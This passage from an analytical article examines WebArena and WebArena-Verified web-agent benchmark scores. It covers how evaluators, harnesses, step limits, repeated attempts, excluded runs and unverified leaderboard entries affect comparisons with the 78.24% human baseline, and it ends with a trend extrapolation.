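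No one appears to have published a human score for WebArena-Verified. GPT-5.4's 67.3% is 11 points below the students' 78.24%, but the students worked from the old instructions and did not have to fill in a task type or an error code. Under the new rules, they could score higher if the old evaluators had wrongly failed them, or lower if they chose wrong codes or had passed because of faulty references.

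El Hattami and colleagues recommend averaging scores by template, which is closer to how the human test weighted its tasks and would remove one obstacle to comparing agents with people. Their release also includes a tool that lets a person control the browser, prompts them for the task type and status afterwards, and saves the answer and network traffic for scoring. A team could use it to test people on the verified tasks. Rescoring the students' old recordings would take less effort, but it would not work for tasks whose instructions have since changed in substance.

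## Comparing agents' scores and extending the trend

Two WebArena scores can differ by about ten points even when both agents rely mainly on the same language model. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 58.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent from GBOX AI that also relies on Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.0%, according to Steel.dev's results tracker, and H Company's Surfer 2, which also uses the model, scored 69.6%.

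Before comparing two scores, a reader should check the task set and version, the evaluator, the harness, the step limit, the number of attempts, any help with particular sites and the denominator of the success rate. The reader should also check whether the developers published their trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what the agent saw and did.

### Tasks and evaluators

Two models can rank differently on different versions of the tasks. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same harness on both WebArena and WebArena-Verified. Opus 4.6 scored higher on the original, 68.0% to 65.6%, but Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on the full verified set. The two versions differ in both wording and scoring, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, and a gap of 2.4 points could also be chance.

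Some teams test agents on only part of WebArena. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used 381 of its tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 51.2% of them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpAgent*, report 71.6% for an agent that uses Gemini 3 Pro as its planner. Because the tasks and the harness both differ, the scores don't show how much of the 20-point gap comes from OpAgent's design. Despite its name, *WebArena-Pro* (2026) is a newer benchmark with its own tasks, so its top score of 62.3% is not a WebArena score.

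The evaluator also varies between teams. Anthropic replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge of fuzzy matches and rewrote the judge's prompt. For Surfer 2, H Company replaced the exact-match and must-include checks as well. Opus 4.6's 68.0% and Surfer 2's 69.6% therefore come from different evaluators, and neither is the original.

### Harness, prompts and step limits

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. With WebArena's own agent, GPT-4o scored 13.1% on the benchmark's public leaderboard in May 2024, while *WebNavigator* (2026) reports 21.1% for the same agent and model. In BrowserGym, ServiceNow's harness, GPT-4o scored 23.5%. WebOperator, an agent that also uses GPT-4o to rate possible actions and write checklists, reached 54.6% in December 2025. Steel.dev could not establish which release of GPT-4o WebOperator used, so updates to the model may explain part of the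 rise.

A single instruction can change an agent's score. Zhou and colleagues' GPT-4 agent completed 11.70% of tasks when its prompt warned that some might be impossible, and 14.41% without the warning. The warning probably made the agent give up on tasks it could have done, and the difference amounts to 22 tasks. People usually quote 14.41%, but 11.70% is more comparable to the human result because the students tested received similar advice. The leaderboard lists 14.9% for the run without the warning, four tasks more than the paper. In their work on Surfer 2, Andreux and colleagues found that small changes in wording moved accuracy by 5% to 10%.

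Step limits have grown since Zhou and colleagues stopped agents after 30 steps. NVIDIA allowed its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt models 100. Surfer 2's planner can take 20 steps and assign subtasks of up to 50 steps each.

A result on WebArena-Verified suggests how much a higher step limit can raise an agent's score. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent, NorthCUA-Pro, that completed 600 of the 812 tasks. Its successful runs took a median of ten decisions, but 24 of them took at least 50. With a limit of 30, the agent would have failed those 24 tasks, lowering its score by three percentage points, unless it had found shorter routes. It would also have failed any that took 31 to 49.

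### Help with particular sites

WebArena has only a few websites, so developers can prepare an agent for each one. SteP, an agent from 2024, followed high-level plans that people had worked out. OpenAI wrote separate prompts for each site when it tested Operator, its browser agent. Andreux and colleagues say OpenAI's approach loosely inspired the short prompts they gave Surfer 2 for each category of site "to improve grounding and consistency".

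Other agents collect this knowledge themselves. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes an agent that explores the sites beforehand and starts every task with the resulting memory. The developers reset the memory after each task so that what the agent learns on one test task can't help with the next. Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system, reuses procedures from tasks it judges successful, so its result on a task can depend on the tasks before it.

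Such preparation is reasonable if the goal is to automate a known website, since an employee also learns the company's software. But the resulting score is weaker evidence of how an agent would perform on unfamiliar sites. The students had only general guidelines, so agents with general prompts, like Anthropic's, are more comparable to them.

### One attempt or ten

Surfer 2's 69.6% is its pass@1, the share of tasks it solved in one attempt. Its pass@10, the share it solved at least once in ten attempts, is 84.9%. Andreux and colleagues write that Surfer 2 exceeds human performance "with multiple attempts", and on WebArena this claim is based on pass@10. With one attempt, the agent scores almost nine points below the students' 78.24%.

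The students apparently had one scored attempt per task, and with ten they would surely have corrected some of their mistakes. A person using the agent would also need to know which of its ten attempts had worked. For a task such as posting a question, the agent might leave nine unwanted posts on the forum. Andreux and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts mainly show what the agent can do and don't make a single run more reliable.

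Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the evaluator passes a wrong answer. Suppose each failed attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake. A task that the agent never completes would then have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten attempts. Real errors are probably less independent, because an agent often repeats the same wrong answer, but false positives can only raise a pass@10 score.

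Other teams report multiple runs differently. Anthropic averages its scores over five runs, so they estimate the success rate of a single attempt. Guo and colleagues report a pass@5 of 38.1% for the single model they trained, meaning that it solved 38.1% of tasks at least once in five attempts. Their 71.6% is for the larger system, which has separate parts for planning, locating page elements, checking progress and summarising.

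### Runs without a result

The highest score on Steel.dev's tracker is 74.34%, from an agent called WebTactix in February 2026. The *WebTactix* project page lists 594 successes, 205 failures and 13 tasks marked "N/A", for a total of 812. The percentage is 594 out of 799 because the team left out the 13 tasks, which the team says had no valid evaluation outcome in the run logs.

Over all 812 tasks, WebTactix scores 73.15% if the 13 tasks without a result count as failures and 74.75% if they count as successes. Both scores are higher than OpAgent's 71.6%. Leaving the 13 out is harmless if something unrelated to the agent interrupted the runs, but it inflates the agent's score if hard tasks were more likely to end without a result. Eight of the 13 were on GitLab, where WebTactix had its lowest success rate on any single site.

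### The public leaderboard

The WebArena team keeps the leaderboard as a shared spreadsheet, and developers send in their results by email or comment. The results for two agents, from DeepSky and Narada AI, are labeled "self-reported". Since September 2024, the team has required submissions to include raw trajectories, which record what the agent observed and the action it chose at each step. Outsiders can check these for wrongly scored tasks or forbidden shortcuts, but publishing them does not mean anyone has.

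Some high entries have little public evidence to support them. Jace.AI's 57.1% dates from August 2024, just before the rule. The company provided screenshots and descriptions of actions, but its agent is proprietary and it has not named the underlying models. WebPilot's 37.2%, from the same month, comes with a paper but no code or trajectories.

DeepSky's 66.9% dates from September 2025, a year after the rule took effect. Steel.dev found no separate public source for it. The trajectory link in DeepSky's row leads to a folder belonging to another entrant, GBOX AI, perhaps because of a spreadsheet error. Outsiders have no good way to confirm any of these scores without the missing evidence, though the scores may be correct.

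Steel.dev's tracker covers 52 systems and adds notes on models, code and denominators. It ranks results from a modified evaluator only if the row includes a note about the change, and it omits Surfer 2 and Anthropic's own tests. Its top score is therefore the highest among the results it accepts, but not necessarily among all reported results.

### Frontier models in 2026

Several leading models have published scores on the original WebArena from early 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 68.0% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.6%, while Moonshot AI reported 58.9% for Kimi K2.5. Developers have mostly reported results on other tests for newer models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, but none on WebArena. The newest models' scores on the original tasks appear to be unreported, which isn't evidence that they would score below the human baseline.

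More results exist for WebArena-Verified. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* combines published scores with its developers' own runs:

| Model | Score on WebArena-Verified | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% | Developers' own model |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6% | Run by NorthCUA's developers |
| Kimi-K3 | 71.6% | Published elsewhere |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.3% | Published elsewhere |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | Run by NorthCUA's developers |
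| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.8% | Run by NorthCUA's developers |

With 812 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the order of the middle four scores means little. The students did not work under the verified rules, so their 78.24% is not a baseline for this table.

### The best scores over time

These are the successive best reported scores on the original benchmark, including results from modified evaluators:

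| Date | System | Main model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | WebArena's own agent | GPT-4 | 14.9% |
| April 2024 | SteP | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5% |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI | Undisclosed | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | Computer-Using Agent | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | Undisclosed | 61.7% |
| September 2025 | DeepSky | Undisclosed | 66.9% |
| October 2025 | Surfer 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 | 69.6% |
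| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.3% |

NEC's agent scored higher in 2026, at 75.7% on all 812 tasks. The table omits it because people checked every verdict, which makes its scoring very different from the rest.

Publications that cite the human figure don't always compare it with current results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) gives about 78% for humans and 35% to 45% for the best agents. By then, the best reported scores had been above 70% for six months.

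The table tracks whole systems, so it is a poor measure of progress in models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, attributes the rise from about 14% to 61.7% to agents converging on designs with separate parts for planning, execution and memory. Models also improved over that period, and we can't separate the two causes from the scores alone. WebTactix's lead suggests that design matters a great deal. The system explores several pages in parallel before choosing where to continue, and it outscored a simpler harness running Opus 4.6 despite using DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model.

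Anthropic argues that its scores are not directly comparable with those of multi-agent systems, because those systems use custom harnesses. Anthropic's tests are better suited to measuring models, because it kept the same harness and judge. The score rose 7.1 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

### Is the gap to the human figure real?

WebTactix's 73.15% is 5.1 points below the students' 78.24%. If both sets of tasks are treated as random samples, the standard error of the difference is

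√(0.7315 × 0.2685 / 812 + 0.7824 × 0.2176 / 170) = 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.8 to 12.0 points, so the data are compatible with an agent slightly better than the students or one far worse. With the published 74.34%, the gap is 3.9 points and the interval runs from −3.0 to 10.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human side, which has only 170 tasks.

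The calculation is rough. It leaves out differences between the five students and treats tasks from the same template as unrelated, which both make the interval too narrow. It also treats the two samples as independent, although the students' tasks came from the same benchmark. Comparing results on the same tasks could be more precise.

### Extending the line

From August 2024 to February 2026, the best score rose from Jace.AI's 57.14% to 74.34%, or 0.96 points a month. The table below shows when a line with that slope crosses 71%, 78% and 84%, roughly the bottom, middle and top of the human figure's confidence interval. It is an illustration, not a forecast. The table also shows the effect of counting WebTactix's 13 missing runs as failures, and of starting from WebPilot's 37.2% in August 2024 instead of Jace.AI's score.

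| Human level | Published scores | Missing runs counted as failures | Starting from WebPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | October 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| 78% | June 2026 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| 84% | December 2026 | February 2027 | July 2026 |

With the published scores, the date when the trend crosses the human rate varies by almost 14 months, depending on where in the interval the true human rate lies. Replacing Jace.AI's score with WebPilot's more than doubles the slope and makes the latest crossing date five months earlier. Neither entry comes with full trajectories, so the slope depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check.

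The leading score has fallen below the straight-line trend, which would have reached about 83% by November 2026. WebTactix still led Steel.dev's tracker that month with 74.3%. Progress may have slowed, or developers may have stopped submitting results for an old benchmark and moved to WebArena-Verified and other tests.

Evaluator errors could also flatten the trend in scores. Suppose the evaluator rejects every correct answer on the hardest 15% of tasks. While agents can complete only 60% of the benchmark, these errors don't affect their scores, because they would fail those tasks anyway. Once agents can complete 85%, their scores stop rising, even if they go on to complete every task. If the faulty tasks are instead spread evenly across difficulty levels, scores rise more slowly throughout, and the maximum is still 85%.

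Gains have also been small on WebArena-Verified, despite its repaired evaluators. OpenAI reported that scores rose from 47.3% with GPT-5.2 to 75.0% with GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work, but by only 1.9 points on WebArena-Verified. Remaining scoring faults could explain the small gain, and so could the difficulty of the tasks. NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of the verified tasks on a single site but only 17 of the 48 that span several. However, 181 of its 212 failures were on single-site tasks, so the multi-site tasks can't account for most of its shortfall.
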